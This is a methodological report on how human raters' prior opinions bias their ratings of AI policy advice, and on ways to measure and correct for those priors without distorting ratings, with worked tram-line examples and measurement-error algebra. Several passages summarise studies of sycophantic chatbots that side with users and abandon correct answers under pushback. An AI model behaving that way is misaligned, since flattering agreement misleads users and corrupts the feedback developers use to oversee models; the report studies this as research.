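# Measuring evaluators' priors without asking just before the rating

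## Why evaluators' priors are measured, and how asking can change the rating

Developers of AI systems rely on human ratings to judge which answers are good. Raters score an answer or pick the better of two. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (a common way of shaping a chatbot after its initial training), developers train the model towards those judgments. Raters' own opinions can affect their ratings. Someone who favours rent control, for example, will tend to score a memo for it more generously than an equally good memo against it. A rater's *prior* is what they believed about the question before seeing the advice. It has a direction, for or against, and a strength. The *prior-agreement effect* is the change in a rating caused by the advice agreeing or disagreeing with that prior, at equal quality.

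An analyst who knew every rater's prior could estimate this effect and subtract it. The obvious way to learn the priors is *direct elicitation*, which means asking raters for them in the same session, just before they see and rate the advice. But asking can cause *reactivity*, a change in a person's later answers caused by the measurement itself. If a question about rent control changes how raters then score the memo, the analyst ends up correcting ratings that they would not have given without the question.

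### Advice that nobody can check

Priors affect ratings less when raters can check the answer, as they can by running code. Strategic and policy advice can't be checked this way, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the other choice. A city that builds a tram line never sees the same years without one. Even the outcomes of strategic decisions that can be observed arrive late, as *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) points out, and they are hard to interpret, because a firm's advantage may come from luck as easily as from foresight. That paper has people and models predict live business outcomes before anyone knows them. This works for forecasts, but it doesn't settle whether a recommendation was right, since a venture can succeed and still have been the worse of two options.

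So raters rely on judgment, and their judgments differ a great deal. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) draws on a startup competition in which 137 investors made 541 evaluations of 138 business plans. The intraclass correlation between individual judges, a measure of agreement that reaches 1 when judges match perfectly, was only 0.25. Roughly a quarter of the variation in scores came from the plans, and the rest came from the judges and from chance. A rater's own views could therefore have a large effect on a score, though the figure doesn't show that prior beliefs caused the disagreement, and the plans came from entrepreneurs rather than from an AI.

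On policy questions, people also disagree about values. Two people can accept the same forecast of a carbon tax's effects and still disagree about whether to adopt one, so even a perfect forecast would leave the rating partly a matter of opinion.

### Experiments in which agreement raised the rating

The study closest to policy advice is *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 7,434 people in the United States and gave each person four issues from a pool of twenty, which included abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue, participants stated their position, read one AI response to a question about it, and rated the response on five-point scales, which the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1. Approval of responses that argued for only one side averaged about 0.75 among people on that side and just under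 0.5 among people on the other. Both groups rated the same set of responses, so differences in writing quality cannot explain the gap.

Ratings depended on how the question was worded. Approval was somewhat under 10 percent lower for balanced responses, which gave each side a paragraph, than for responses that took the participant's side, but agreement that the response was "fair" fell by no more than about 2 percent. The drop in approval also varied by issue. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for a balanced answer than for one that took their side. One participant who disliked a balanced answer on vouchers explained, "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

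Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied whether a chatbot sided with its users. In two of their three preregistered experiments, participants imagined themselves in a personal dispute adapted from a Reddit forum whose readers had ruled against the person they were playing. They read an AI reply that either followed the readers' verdict or contradicted it by taking the participant's side. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own, over eight rounds, with a chatbot instructed to treat their conduct as justified or as unjustified. Participants rated the agreeable replies higher on a 7-point scale of response quality, by 0.64, 0.90 and 0.46 points in the three experiments, a rise of roughly 9 to 15 percent.

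The 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues describes the procedure of the first imagined-dispute experiment. Participants read the scenario and the reply, wrote down their impressions, and only then rated the reply and judged their own conduct. Nobody asked them for a verdict beforehand, so agreeable answers can have an advantage even when people aren't first asked for their views. However, the experiment assigned people a side and never measured how strongly they held it. It also had no neutral reply, so its figures combine a reward for agreement with a penalty for disagreement. People defending their own behaviour also have more at stake than people with a view on trams, so the exact size of the effect is a poor guide to how people rate answers about policy.

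In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 participants each discussed three policy proposals (stronger content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one of four versions of the same model. One version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were told to be agreeable to differing degrees, and the baseline had no such instructions. On a separate factual test in which a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, final accuracy was 81.9 percent for the accuracy-first version, 59.6 percent for the baseline and 8.7 percent for the most agreeable version. Participants nonetheless rated the accuracy-first version lowest. On a five-point scale, its adjusted scores were 0.71 to 0.81 points below the others for respect and 0.47 to 0.64 points below for satisfaction, and participants trusted it about half a point less than the baseline.

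Naveed and Fain call this the accuracy-approval gap. It is weaker evidence for a prior-agreement effect than it may look, because their instructions changed tone along with agreement, and a blunt tone alone could lower a score for respect. Accuracy and approval were also measured in different tasks, so the participants were not knowingly marking down correct answers.

More agreement does not always mean a higher score, either. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had about 1,500 people work through decisions drawn from a set of 30, on topics such as investing, sharing money with a stranger and forecasting. Participants stated which way they were leaning and then, in two of the three conditions, talked to a chatbot. They rated the more sycophantic of the two chatbots as less useful and less enjoyable. But even for the ordinary chatbot, 62 percent of the considerations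 it raised favoured the participant's leaning, compared with 77 percent for the more sycophantic one. Naveed and Fain likewise found no significant gain from making their baseline more agreeable. The most likely explanation is that the benefit of agreement levels off, and that raters notice the difference between support and opposition much more than the difference between support and fawning.

A rater may want an adviser to share their values as well as their view of which option is best, and a prior about the options captures only the second. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) offered 121 people three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas. The most popular, with 40 percent of choices, argued from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. Park and colleagues inferred the favoured option from a values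 questionnaire and did not ask for a stance on each dilemma, so some participants may already have preferred the option the adviser recommended. They also recorded which adviser participants chose, not how participants rated the quality of the advice.

### A model of the rating

A simple equation is enough to show what a correction needs:

R = q + b·s·p + noise

R is the rating and q is the quality of the advice, on the same scale. The side the advice takes, s, is +1 for and −1 against. The rater's prior, p, runs from −1 (firmly against) through 0 (no leaning) to +1 (firmly for). The product s·p is positive when the advice and the rater agree and negative when they disagree. The size of the agreement effect, b, is the number of points that full agreement adds to the rating and full disagreement subtracts from it.

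Take a city deciding whether to build a tram line, with invented numbers throughout. Raters score two AI memos on a 7-point scale. The memo for the line has a true quality of 4.0 and the memo against it 5.0. The raters' mean prior is +0.5, mildly in favour, and b is 0.8. The memo for the line gains 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and averages 4.4; the memo against loses 0.4 and averages 4.6. A true gap of 1.0 has shrunk to 0.2. Individual raters, leaving out noise, would score the memos like this:

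| Rater's prior | Memo for the tram | Memo against | Lead of the memo against |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| 0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| +0.5 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| +1 | 4.8 | 4.2 | −0.6 |

The order flips once the mean prior passes 0.625. Hiring more raters from the same city would not help, because averaging reduces the noise but not the term b·s·p. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue similarly in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that aggregation does not remove a shift shared by many raters working under stress. They present this as a hypothesis, without data, but the arithmetic also holds for a shared belief. A panel whose priors averaged zero would need no correction, but recruiting one requires knowing the raters' priors, just as the correction does.

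After measuring the priors, the analyst regresses the ratings on s·p, with a separate intercept for each memo. The slope estimates b, and the intercepts estimate the two qualities. This works only if priors vary between raters and are unrelated to anything else that affects the ratings, such as a general generosity towards AI.

An effect of 0.8 is plausible. In Stray and colleagues' results, people who agreed with a one-sided response rated their approval about 0.27 higher on the 0-to-1 scale than people who disagreed. On a 7-point scale, which has six steps, that difference is about 1.6 points, or 0.8 in each direction. This conversion assumes that every participant held a full-strength position, so b would be larger for a firm prior. The personal disputes studied by Cheng and colleagues give a smaller effect, about 0.2 to 0.45 points in each direction.

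The equation may be too simple. It assumes that agreement raises a rating as much as disagreement lowers it, so a balanced response of similar quality should score midway between the two one-sided results, near 0.61. In the same data, balanced responses scored 0.68 and 0.69 on the two sides. Raters may value balance for its own sake, or disagreement may lower ratings more than agreement raises them; the averages are consistent with both explanations. The variation between issues is also a reason to estimate b separately for each topic.

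### How the question could change the score

Asking first might alter a rating in at least four ways. The most obvious is salience. A rater who would otherwise have judged the tram memo on its sourcing and clarity has just been thinking about which side to be on, and now reads it as a verdict on that side. Another is pressure to be consistent. A rater who has ticked "in favour" may feel that scoring the opposing memo highly amounts to backing down. Both effects would make b larger.

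Raters may also guess the study's purpose when a question about trams is followed at once by a one-sided memo about trams. People who suspect a test of bias may try especially hard to be fair to the other side, which would make b smaller. Finally, the question may prompt more thought. Someone with no opinion has to form one, and someone with a vague opinion may rehearse the arguments for it. This extra thought could strengthen or weaken the prior. It could also make the rater more alert to the memo's actual strengths and faults, which would change the response to q.

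Some of these possibilities do more harm than others. Suppose that asking raises b in the tram example from 0.8 to 1.0. Both memos now average 4.5, so the raw gap disappears. An analyst who estimates b from these same raters will get 1.0, subtract the right amount, and recover 4.0 and 5.0. The harm comes from applying that estimate to raters who weren't asked. Their raw means are still 4.4 and 4.6, and a correction using 1.0 turns these into 3.9 and 5.1, a gap of 1.2 instead of the true 1.0. A change in how raters respond to quality is worse, because no adjustment for priors will undo it.

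The studies above cannot show how often any of this happens, because Stray and colleagues, Naveed and Fain, and Conlon and Schwardmann all asked every participant the question. That would take experiments that ask only some raters first. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, among people who never talked to a chatbot, the final choices of those leaning one way and those leaning the other differed by about one standard deviation. That could mean that a single click measures a prior well, or that people who have declared a leaning tend to stick to it.

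### Ways of learning a prior without asking first

Other designs avoid asking about the prior just before the rating, but they generally measure it less exactly. Researchers can ask in a separate session days or weeks earlier, hoping that raters will forget the question but keep the same opinion. Asking after the rating doesn't affect the score but may record an opinion that the advice has already changed. Naveed and Fain's participants changed theirs in about 37 percent of discussions. Researchers can also use a rater's past votes on related matters to form an *inferred prior*, an estimate from existing records that requires no question. They can infer a prior from the rater's own writing too, using a *stance classifier*, a model that labels a text as for, against or neutral on a stated question. If a rater has left no usable record, researchers can instead ask a *matched proxy rater*, someone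 who resembles the rater on chosen traits.

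## Evidence on what asking first does to later judgments

Economists and psychologists have run experiments that ask only some people for a first view, mostly with guesses about quantities. Political scientists have done the same with opinions on policy, and a few recent teams have done it with AI assistants. The results are mixed, partly because the groups that weren't asked did different things in the meantime.

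### Putting a first estimate on record

In *Information Processing and Commitment*, Falk and Zimmermann (2018) had some participants write down an estimate before they received more information about the right answer. Their final beliefs were substantially less accurate than those of participants who had written nothing beforehand. Falk and Zimmermann attribute this to an internal desire to act consistently.

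The same two economists had described an experiment of this kind in a 2011 working paper, *Preferences for Consistency*. Participants sat round a table and estimated how many peas were in a bowl that held 3,000, earning up to 10 euros for accuracy. One group of 28 wrote down an estimate, which the experimenter recorded. They then received a sheet saying that group averages are often close to the truth and that an earlier group had averaged 2,615, and they could revise their estimates. The other 26 looked at the bowl for about as long and received the same sheet, but wrote nothing until they had read it.

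The first group's final estimates were on average 512 peas further from the truth than the second group's. Only about 28 percent fell within 300 of the figure on the sheet, compared with 54 percent in the second group. Yet 23 of the 28 people could have improved on their first estimate by copying that figure. With so few people, and estimates ranging from 500 to 5,800, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The design is still informative because both groups had time to form a view and differed in whether they had committed to it in front of someone.

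The working paper also offers a model of why people stick. Some people know which of two options is right for them and others are unsure. Those who know never switch, so switching marks a person as unsure. An unsure person who has chosen one option, and then learns something that speaks against it, will still repeat the choice if

α·β ≥ 1 − 2l

Here α is the share of people who know, β is how much the person cares about seeming to be one of them, and l is the probability that the first choice is right after all. The right-hand side is the expected loss from sticking with that choice. Strong contrary evidence pushes l towards 0 and raises that loss, while weak evidence leaves l near one half, where almost any wish to look consistent is enough to make the person stick. Advice that nobody can check is usually weak evidence. A memo against the tram rarely proves a supporter wrong, so a supporter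 who has just ticked "in favour" loses little by staying in favour. But the model is about repeating a choice, and a rater can also stay consistent by praising the opposing memo while keeping their own view.

The pull toward consistency gets stronger when other people reward it. In another of the 2011 experiments, 64 participants estimated the number of e's in each of two texts, knowing that both contained the same number. They also knew that someone would choose between them and another participant for a further paid task, seeing only how far apart each person's two estimates were. Their two estimates differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 among 72 participants who were not up for selection. In the first group, a small difference was no longer associated with accurate estimates. A rating platform that drops workers for inconsistent answers could create the same pressure. Removing the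 audience may not remove all of that pressure, though, if the desire to be consistent is internal, as the 2018 article concludes.

In all of these tasks the later question was the same as the first, or nearly so, but the 2011 paper includes one study in which the questions differed. Falk and Zimmermann gave 95 students a description of a horrible murder and asked whether they would approve of locking the offender up for life. Of the 48 students asked only that question, 44 (92 percent) approved. The other 47 were first asked whether they agreed that everybody deserves a second chance, including dangerous criminals, and only 32 of them (68 percent) then approved of the life sentence. So answering one question can affect the answer to a different one, which would have to happen for stating a view on trams to affect the rating of a memo. However, the first question was slanted and pushed people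 in one direction. A neutral question about trams would more likely move supporters' and opponents' ratings further apart, which would increase the agreement effect, b, without changing the average much.

A donation experiment in the same paper suggests another problem, which is that people may act to match an answer they gave only because they were asked. Half of the 64 participants answered a hypothetical question about how much of 15 euros they would give to charity. The question was in the middle of a longer questionnaire and was followed by some quiz questions. Everyone then received 15 euros and decided how much to actually give. Those who had answered the question gave 5.38 euros on average, and the others gave 7.63. The hypothetical answers averaged only 4.27 euros, so they were a poor predictor of what people would have given without being asked. Yet nearly two thirds of those asked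 gave exactly the amount they had named. The same could happen with priors. A rater might give a hasty answer about the tram line and then rate the memos to match. The measured prior would then predict the ratings very well, even though it wasn't what the rater had believed before being asked.

### Having a view before the advice arrives

Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, seem to have found the opposite. Some people made their own estimate, saw advice and then revised their estimate, while others saw the advice before forming any opinion. In all five studies, the people who saw the advice first gave fewer estimates close to it. They seemed to take the advice as a starting point and adjust away from it, and lower confidence in the advice accounted for the effect. In the third study, they were also more likely to judge the advice unfavourably and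 to look for further cues.

The two findings can both be true, because the unasked groups differed. In the pea experiment everyone looked at the bowl before the advice arrived, so the comparison isolates the effect of writing an estimate down. Rader and colleagues' comparison group hadn't yet formed an opinion, so their studies also measure the effect of thinking about the question independently. The advice in their studies was also "representative", meaning the median of people's independent estimates. Someone who works out an answer and then sees median advice will often find the two close, which is a reason to trust the advice. In the pea experiment the guesses were so scattered that few people could have found the advice close to their own.

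Both effects can appear in the same data. In an invented example, the advice is 100, and two people have already written down 98 and 160. The first takes the advice as confirmation and answers 100, while the second concedes a little and answers 150. Two people who had written nothing might both start from 100 and move to 110. One answer from the pair who wrote first matches the advice exactly, compared with none from the other pair, but the first pair's average distance from the advice is larger (25 against 10). Counting the answers that match the advice and averaging their distance from it can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about asking first.

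Direct elicitation makes raters think about the question and also puts their view on record, so either process could operate. The third study is the closest to a rating task because participants judged the advice itself. If its result carries over, asking first would lead raters to rate moderate advice somewhat higher. A uniform rise would do little damage, because it would not change the gap between the two tram memos. But a memo that argues for one side seldom expresses the median opinion. A rater with a firm view would often find the memo far from it, and these results give no reason to expect a higher rating in that case.

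### Survey experiments that ask twice

Opinions on policy are closer to the present problem than judgments about peas. In a typical survey experiment, researchers show respondents different information or wording, then ask their opinion once. Many researchers have avoided also asking beforehand because they feared respondents would stick to their first answer, hiding the effect of the information.

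Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared the two designs in six studies in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*. Asking beforehand tended to give the same results with much less noise. In their study of genetically modified foods, 40.5 percent of respondents gave a different answer the second time, and many of these people believed their opinion hadn't changed. Clifford and colleagues took this to suggest that respondents can't remember their first answer well enough to feel bound by it.

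The six studies that detected no bias could have missed one, because a change in an effect is much harder to detect than the effect itself. Suppose asking shrinks an effect by a fifth, and a researcher compares an asked group with an unasked group of the same size. If the two groups' estimates of the effect are equally noisy, the difference between them has √2 times the standard error (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty) of either one, but is only 0.2 times as large as the effect. Detecting this difference as reliably as the effect itself therefore takes (√2/0.2)² = 50 times as many people in each group. If asking halves the standard error in the asked group, it takes about 31 times as many.

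Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, use data from one of the six studies to show that the standard test for carryover from one question to the next can miss a large distortion in a sample of 453 people. Participants said whether they supported government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in random order. Support for "welfare" was 0.28 points lower on a three-point scale. Liu and Zhang then subtracted 0.20 points from the second answer of everyone who had seen "welfare" first, and the test still found no carryover. Clifford and colleagues' conclusion doesn't rest on that test, because they had a separate group who answered only once.

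Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated the comparison with far more people. They recruited 13,163 US adults through AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits its members by random sampling, and through Prolific and Lucid, where people sign up themselves. Each person took part in six classic experiments and was asked for an opinion once in two of them, chosen at random, and twice in the other four. Three of the experiments gave people information, party cues or a one-sided argument between the two questions. The other three compared two wordings of one question, so people who were asked twice answered both wordings. The table shows how much each effect changed when people answered twice.

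| Experiment | AmeriSpeak | Prolific | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid: told that it is about 1% of the budget | −26% | −39% | −12% |
| Drug imports: told which party is in favour | −56% | −25% | −30% |
| Genetically modified foods: argument for or against | −20% | −10% | −14% |
| Spending on "welfare" or "assistance to the poor" | −21% | −33% | −20% |
| Affirmative action for women or for racial minorities | −17% | −43% | −15% |
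| Methadone clinic two miles or a quarter of a mile away | −11% | +77% | +8% |

The effect was smaller in sixteen of the eighteen comparisons. Pooling them all, Jordan and colleagues estimate that asking twice shrinks an effect by 20 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 11.5 to 28.5. Most of the comparisons were too noisy to be conclusive alone, which fits the arithmetic above and probably explains why the smaller 2021 studies missed the shrinkage. The large increase for the methadone clinic on Prolific remains unexplained. The *American Political Science Review* published the work in 2026 under a new title, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*. Liu and Zhang also report its estimate of the shrinkage as roughly 20 percent.

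Researchers who ask twice usually put as much other material as they can between the two questions. Jordan and colleagues randomly varied the separation from nothing to about twenty short items and found that more separation didn't reduce the shrinkage. Each extra item was associated with slightly more of it, by a little over 1 percent of the average effect. They advise caution about this small trend because the filler often included other questions that people answered twice, which may have taught respondents how the survey worked. Most respondents finished the whole survey in five to ten minutes, so the result doesn't apply to gaps of days or weeks. In a rating session of ordinary length, a few filler questions between the prior and the memo seem to offer little protection.

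Whether people remember their first answer may matter more than how far apart the two questions are. In three of the experiments, people who had answered twice also said whether their opinion had changed since the first question. About 70 percent had given the same answer both times. Of those who hadn't, only 39 percent correctly reported the direction of the change, and half thought their opinion hadn't changed. Among people who correctly described their own change or stability, the effects were 54 percent smaller than in the group asked once. Among the rest, the effects were 2 percent smaller, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

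Jordan and colleagues call this result suggestive evidence that people who remember their first answer stick to it, because the split by recall accuracy is made after the treatment, and the treatment affects who recalls accurately. Recall is harder for people whose views the information changed than for those whose views stayed the same, for whom "about the same" is both easy and correct. Sorting people by accuracy therefore puts more of those who didn't change into the accurate group, which alone would make the effect look smaller there. If memory does matter, being asked first would most affect careful raters, the ones a developer most wants to keep.

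Despite the shrinkage, Jordan and colleagues recommend asking twice in most survey experiments because it roughly halves the standard error. In their simulation of a true effect of 0.20 with about 400 respondents, the estimate was off by an average of 0.079 when people answered once and 0.052 when they answered twice. With about 1,600 respondents, the average errors were nearly equal, at 0.040 and 0.041. Asking once is more accurate in larger samples, because adding respondents reduces noise but not the bias from asking twice.

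That recommendation does not apply well to ratings of advice. The gain in precision comes from asking each person the same question before and after. A stance on trams answers a different question from a rating of the memo, so it removes less of the noise. Survey researchers also mostly want to know whether an effect exists and in which direction, and shrinkage seldom changes those conclusions. In Liu and Zhang's re-analysis of eight papers, the average carryover gap was about a third of the estimated effect, but the typical result would have lost statistical significance only if the gap had been larger than the effect itself. Correcting for priors, however, requires the size of b, which carryover distorts.

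Asking first does not always shrink effects. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, tested two predictions. Asking first could make arguments move people less, because they anchor on their first answer, or more, because they take the second question as an invitation to revise. Their two survey experiments supported the second prediction. The experiments used arguments for and against policies, which are more like one-sided memos than wording changes are. The much larger study by Jordan and colleagues is the better guide to the average effect, but the direction may differ by topic.

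### A first attempt before AI advice

Experiments with AI assistants have mostly tested whether people use the assistant better after trying the task alone. In *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026), 130 people worked on the Monty Hall problem and the bat-and-ball problem, each with five possible answers. One group had no help. A second could consult ChatGPT straight away through ready-made prompts. A third could answer alone first, then saw the same puzzle again with ChatGPT available. The unaided group got 33.0 percent right, the group with immediate help 48.8 percent and the group with a first attempt 66.7 percent.

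Here a first answer went with better final answers, the reverse of what happened with the peas. The most likely reason is that it led people to consult the AI at all. The 41 people with immediate help used only 26 prompts in total, so at least 15 never consulted ChatGPT, although its answers were always correct. The 39 people in the third group used 52 prompts, though the first attempt was optional and some of them may have skipped it. Raters of AI advice are in a different position, because the advice is already in front of them and they have no correct answer to discover. The study is good evidence that a first question can make people engage more with what follows, which was one of the possible effects on a rating. It can't show whether more engaged raters would also weigh a memo's quality differently, because it used puzzles with known answers.

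In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues varied when they asked participants how well they expected an AI adviser to do, and whether they paid them for accuracy. Participants read transcripts of an old television game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and tried to pick out the one telling the truth. They then saw the AI's guess and could switch to it. The AI was right 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time, and only some participants were told how accurate it was. The researchers conclude that people relied too much on the weak advisers because they expected too much of them.

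However, that belief was about the adviser's competence, while a prior in this report is a belief about the answer. Everyone committed to their own answer before seeing the AI's, so there was no unasked group. The researchers also chose the game show because its topics were neutral and unlikely to engage anyone's existing convictions. The neutral topics make the test of lie detection cleaner, but they leave out the convictions that make policy advice hard to rate.

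### From repeated answers to a belief followed by a rating

Most of this evidence comes from people who answer the same question twice, or two close versions of it. Raters of advice would answer two different questions, first where they stand on the tram line and then how good the memo is. This difference can change the direction of the distortion as well as its size. People who want to be consistent change their opinion less after reading new information, which shrinks the information's effect. In ratings, the same motive would enlarge b. The 20 percent shrinkage in survey experiments therefore doesn't show that asking makes b 20 percent too small.

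The figure of a fifth comes from repeated opinions, not ratings, but it may still give a rough indication of scale. Suppose that asking first changes b in the tram example by a fifth, from 0.8 to 0.64 or 0.96. An analyst who uses either value to correct the ratings of raters who weren't asked first gets a gap of 0.84 or 1.16 between the memos instead of the true 1.0. The error is 0.16, compared with 0.8 without any correction. A distortion of this size would be worth avoiding, but it wouldn't make the correction useless.

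Two studies of AI output also recorded a first opinion from everyone, like the rating studies in the previous section. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people give their opinion of four products after reading the product description, again after either an AI summary or customer reviews, and again after the remaining source. AI summaries had more influence when they came before the reviews. But all the participants had already stated an opinion before seeing a summary, so the experiment can't show how they would have reacted if they hadn't. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) likewise compares beliefs before and after an AI's answer. People switched to the AI's opposing position in 21.0 percent of cases and didn't change in 22.1 percent. The share who switched would be too low if giving a first answer makes people stick to it, and too high if it invites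 them to revise it.

One advantage of asking everyone is that the question's effect may cancel out when groups are compared. Liu and Zhang observe that when all participants go through the same first stage, and the researcher randomises only what comes next, the first stage may plausibly have the same average effect on every group. For ratings, this would hold if a question about trams simply made raters more generous or more attentive to both memos. It would fail if the question made them more partisan, because the gap between the memos would then change unless the effects on supporters and opponents balanced out.

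The missing experiment would randomise whether raters state their prior before they rate AI advice. A brief search for one found none, though a longer search might. It would have to get round an awkward feature of the problem, which is that nobody knows the priors of the raters who weren't asked. Random assignment offers a way. The two groups have the same mean prior, apart from chance, so the asked group's answers can stand in for both, provided that the answers are honest. In the equation for ratings, the mean score of the memo for the tram minus that of the memo against it is the difference in quality plus 2b times the mean prior. If asking changes b and leaves the response to quality alone, it changes this gap by

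2 × (change in b) × (mean prior)

The experiment therefore needs a topic on which the raters lean clearly one way. If their mean prior were zero, the gap would stay the same however partisan the question made them, and only the spread of scores would increase.

It would also need to be large. Suppose each person rates one memo, scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and, as in the tram example, b is 0.8 and the mean prior is +0.5. Changing b by a fifth would then move the gap by 0.16 points, and about 11,000 raters would be needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting that at the usual 5 percent significance level. Jordan and colleagues recruited more people than that for their survey experiments.

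## How errors in a measured prior carry into the corrected rating

A prior taken from an earlier survey, old votes or a similar person will be wrong for some raters. The effect on the corrected score depends on the kind of error as well as its size. Some errors leave part of the agreement effect in every corrected score, however many people rate the memos, while others only make the score less certain.

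### Correcting a rating step by step

The analyst first estimates the agreement effect, b, by regressing the ratings on s·p. The next step is to predict how each memo would score with a panel whose prior was neutral (p = 0):

corrected score = mean rating − (estimated b)·s·(mean measured prior)

For the tram memos this gives 4.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 4.0 and 4.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 5.0, which are the true qualities. The correction uses the measured priors both to estimate the slope and to find the panel's mean. An error in the priors can make one of these wrong without affecting the other.

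### Random noise in the measured prior

*Classical error* is random noise added to the true prior. Someone whose true prior is +0.5 might tick +0.7 on one day and +0.3 on another. The measured prior is w = p + u, where p is the true prior and u is noise unrelated to p or to the rating. The noise averages out over a large panel, so the mean prior is still right.

The slope is not. A regression slope is the covariance of the rating with the measured prior, divided by the variance of the measured prior. Noise adds nothing to the covariance, but it does add to the variance:

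estimated slope = b·var(p) / (var(p) + var(u)) = r·b

Here r is the *reliability*, the share of the variance in measured priors that comes from real differences between raters. Raters with a measured prior of +1 have, on average, a less extreme true prior, so their ratings differ from other people's by less than you would expect from the measurement.

A correction that uses r·b removes too little. What stays in each memo's corrected score is

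(1 − r)·b·s·(mean prior)

With a reliability of r = 0.5, the corrected rating is 4.2 for the memo supporting the tram and 4.8 for the memo opposing it, a gap of 0.6 instead of 1.0. In general the corrected gap is 0.2 + 0.8r, so a reliability of 0.9 gives 0.92. Recruiting more raters doesn't change these figures. But even a poor measure gives a gap closer to 1.0 than the raw gap of 0.2, as long as its error is classical.

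This result holds for a linear regression with one noisy predictor. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* (Keogh and White, 2014) explains that with several noisy predictors, classical error can bias a coefficient in either direction. An analyst who also adjusts for a noisy measure of trust in AI therefore can't assume that the estimate of b is too small.

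### Predictions that are right on average

*Berkson error* is the gap between a true prior and a calibrated prediction of it. Calibrated means that raters with a predicted prior of +0.3, for example, have true priors that average +0.3. The true prior p varies around the prediction x, so p = x + e, where e is the Berkson error. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* gives an example from environmental health, in which researchers assign every individual the average exposure of a group. Assigning every rater the average prior of their district would produce much the same error.

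Putting x + e in place of p in the rating equation gives

R = q + b·s·x + (b·s·e + noise)

The part of the prior that the prediction misses adds to the noise, and the slope on s·x is still b. The mean prediction also equals the mean prior, so the average correction is right. *Berkson Error* (2026) points out that regression predictions have this property by construction, at least in the population that supplied the data.

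Using predicted priors instead of exact ones makes the corrected gap less precise. Suppose 400 people each rate one tram memo, their priors have a standard deviation of 0.6, and everything else that affects the ratings has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With exact priors, the corrected gap has a standard error of about 0.20. With predictions that capture a quarter of the variance in priors, the standard error is about 0.30, and getting back to 0.20 would take about 960 raters.

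Calibration can fail on a new population. A model calibrated on a national sample might overstate support for the tram by an amount m among raters in this city. This constant shift changes the intercepts but not the slope, and the corrected gap is off by 2·b·m. If m is 0.1, the gap becomes 1.16.

The prediction's errors must also be unrelated to the rating. Suppose a model predicts priors from votes for the mayor, and the memo supporting the tram praises her. Her voters will score that memo higher than their views on trams would imply, and the regression's estimate of b will include the difference.

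Berkson error also causes more bias when raters pick the better of two answers, because analysts usually model such choices with logistic regression. The error leaves linear models unbiased but can substantially bias log-linear models of yes-or-no outcomes, according to *Biases in estimating the effect of cumulative exposure in log-linear models* (2000). With a true slope of 2 on the log-odds scale and the predictions in the example above, the estimated slope would be about 15 percent too low, based on a standard approximation that Keogh and White also use.

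Whether a machine's errors are classical or Berkson is partly the analyst's choice. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) treat random classifier error as classical because Berkson predictions would have to vary less than the true values, and they find it hard to imagine a classifier like that. Their view is reasonable for a classifier forced to choose a label, but models that predict a number tend to overpredict low values and underpredict high ones, as *Measuring human capital with social media data and machine learning* describes.

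If a stance classifier gives a 70 percent chance that a rater is for the tram and a 30 percent chance that they are against it, the analyst can record either +1, for the more likely stance, or 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. When the probabilities are calibrated, recording +0.4 produces Berkson error and does not bias b. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) adds another reason to keep the probabilities, which is that replacing them with the most likely label can materially affect the precision of a regression that also uses human labels.

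### For-or-against labels

Sometimes a plain "for" or "against" is all there is. If raters' true priors are also two-way (+1 or −1), then the average true prior among people labelled "for" is 2·PPV − 1, where PPV is the share of "for" labels that are right. Among people labelled "against" it is 1 − 2·NPV, where NPV is the share of "against" labels that are right. The labels are 2 units apart, so the slope of the true prior on the label is half the difference between these averages, and the estimated agreement effect is

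b·(PPV + NPV − 1)

This assumes that the mistakes are unrelated to the rating. The factor depends on the raters as well as the classifier. The table is for a classifier that correctly labels 80 percent of supporters (its sensitivity) and 80 percent of opponents (its specificity).

| Raters in favour | PPV | NPV | Shrinkage factor | True mean prior | Mean label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
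| 75% | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.44 | −0.60 | −0.36 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.28 | −0.80 | −0.48 |

When supporters are scarce, many of the people labelled "for" are misclassified opponents. The last two columns also show that the mean label is too close to zero, because a mistake about someone at +1 can only move them down, so the errors don't cancel. In the tram city, where a mean prior of +0.5 would mean that 75 percent are in favour, the correction uses a mean of +0.3 and half the correct slope. The corrected gap is only 0.44, although the classifier is right four times out of five.

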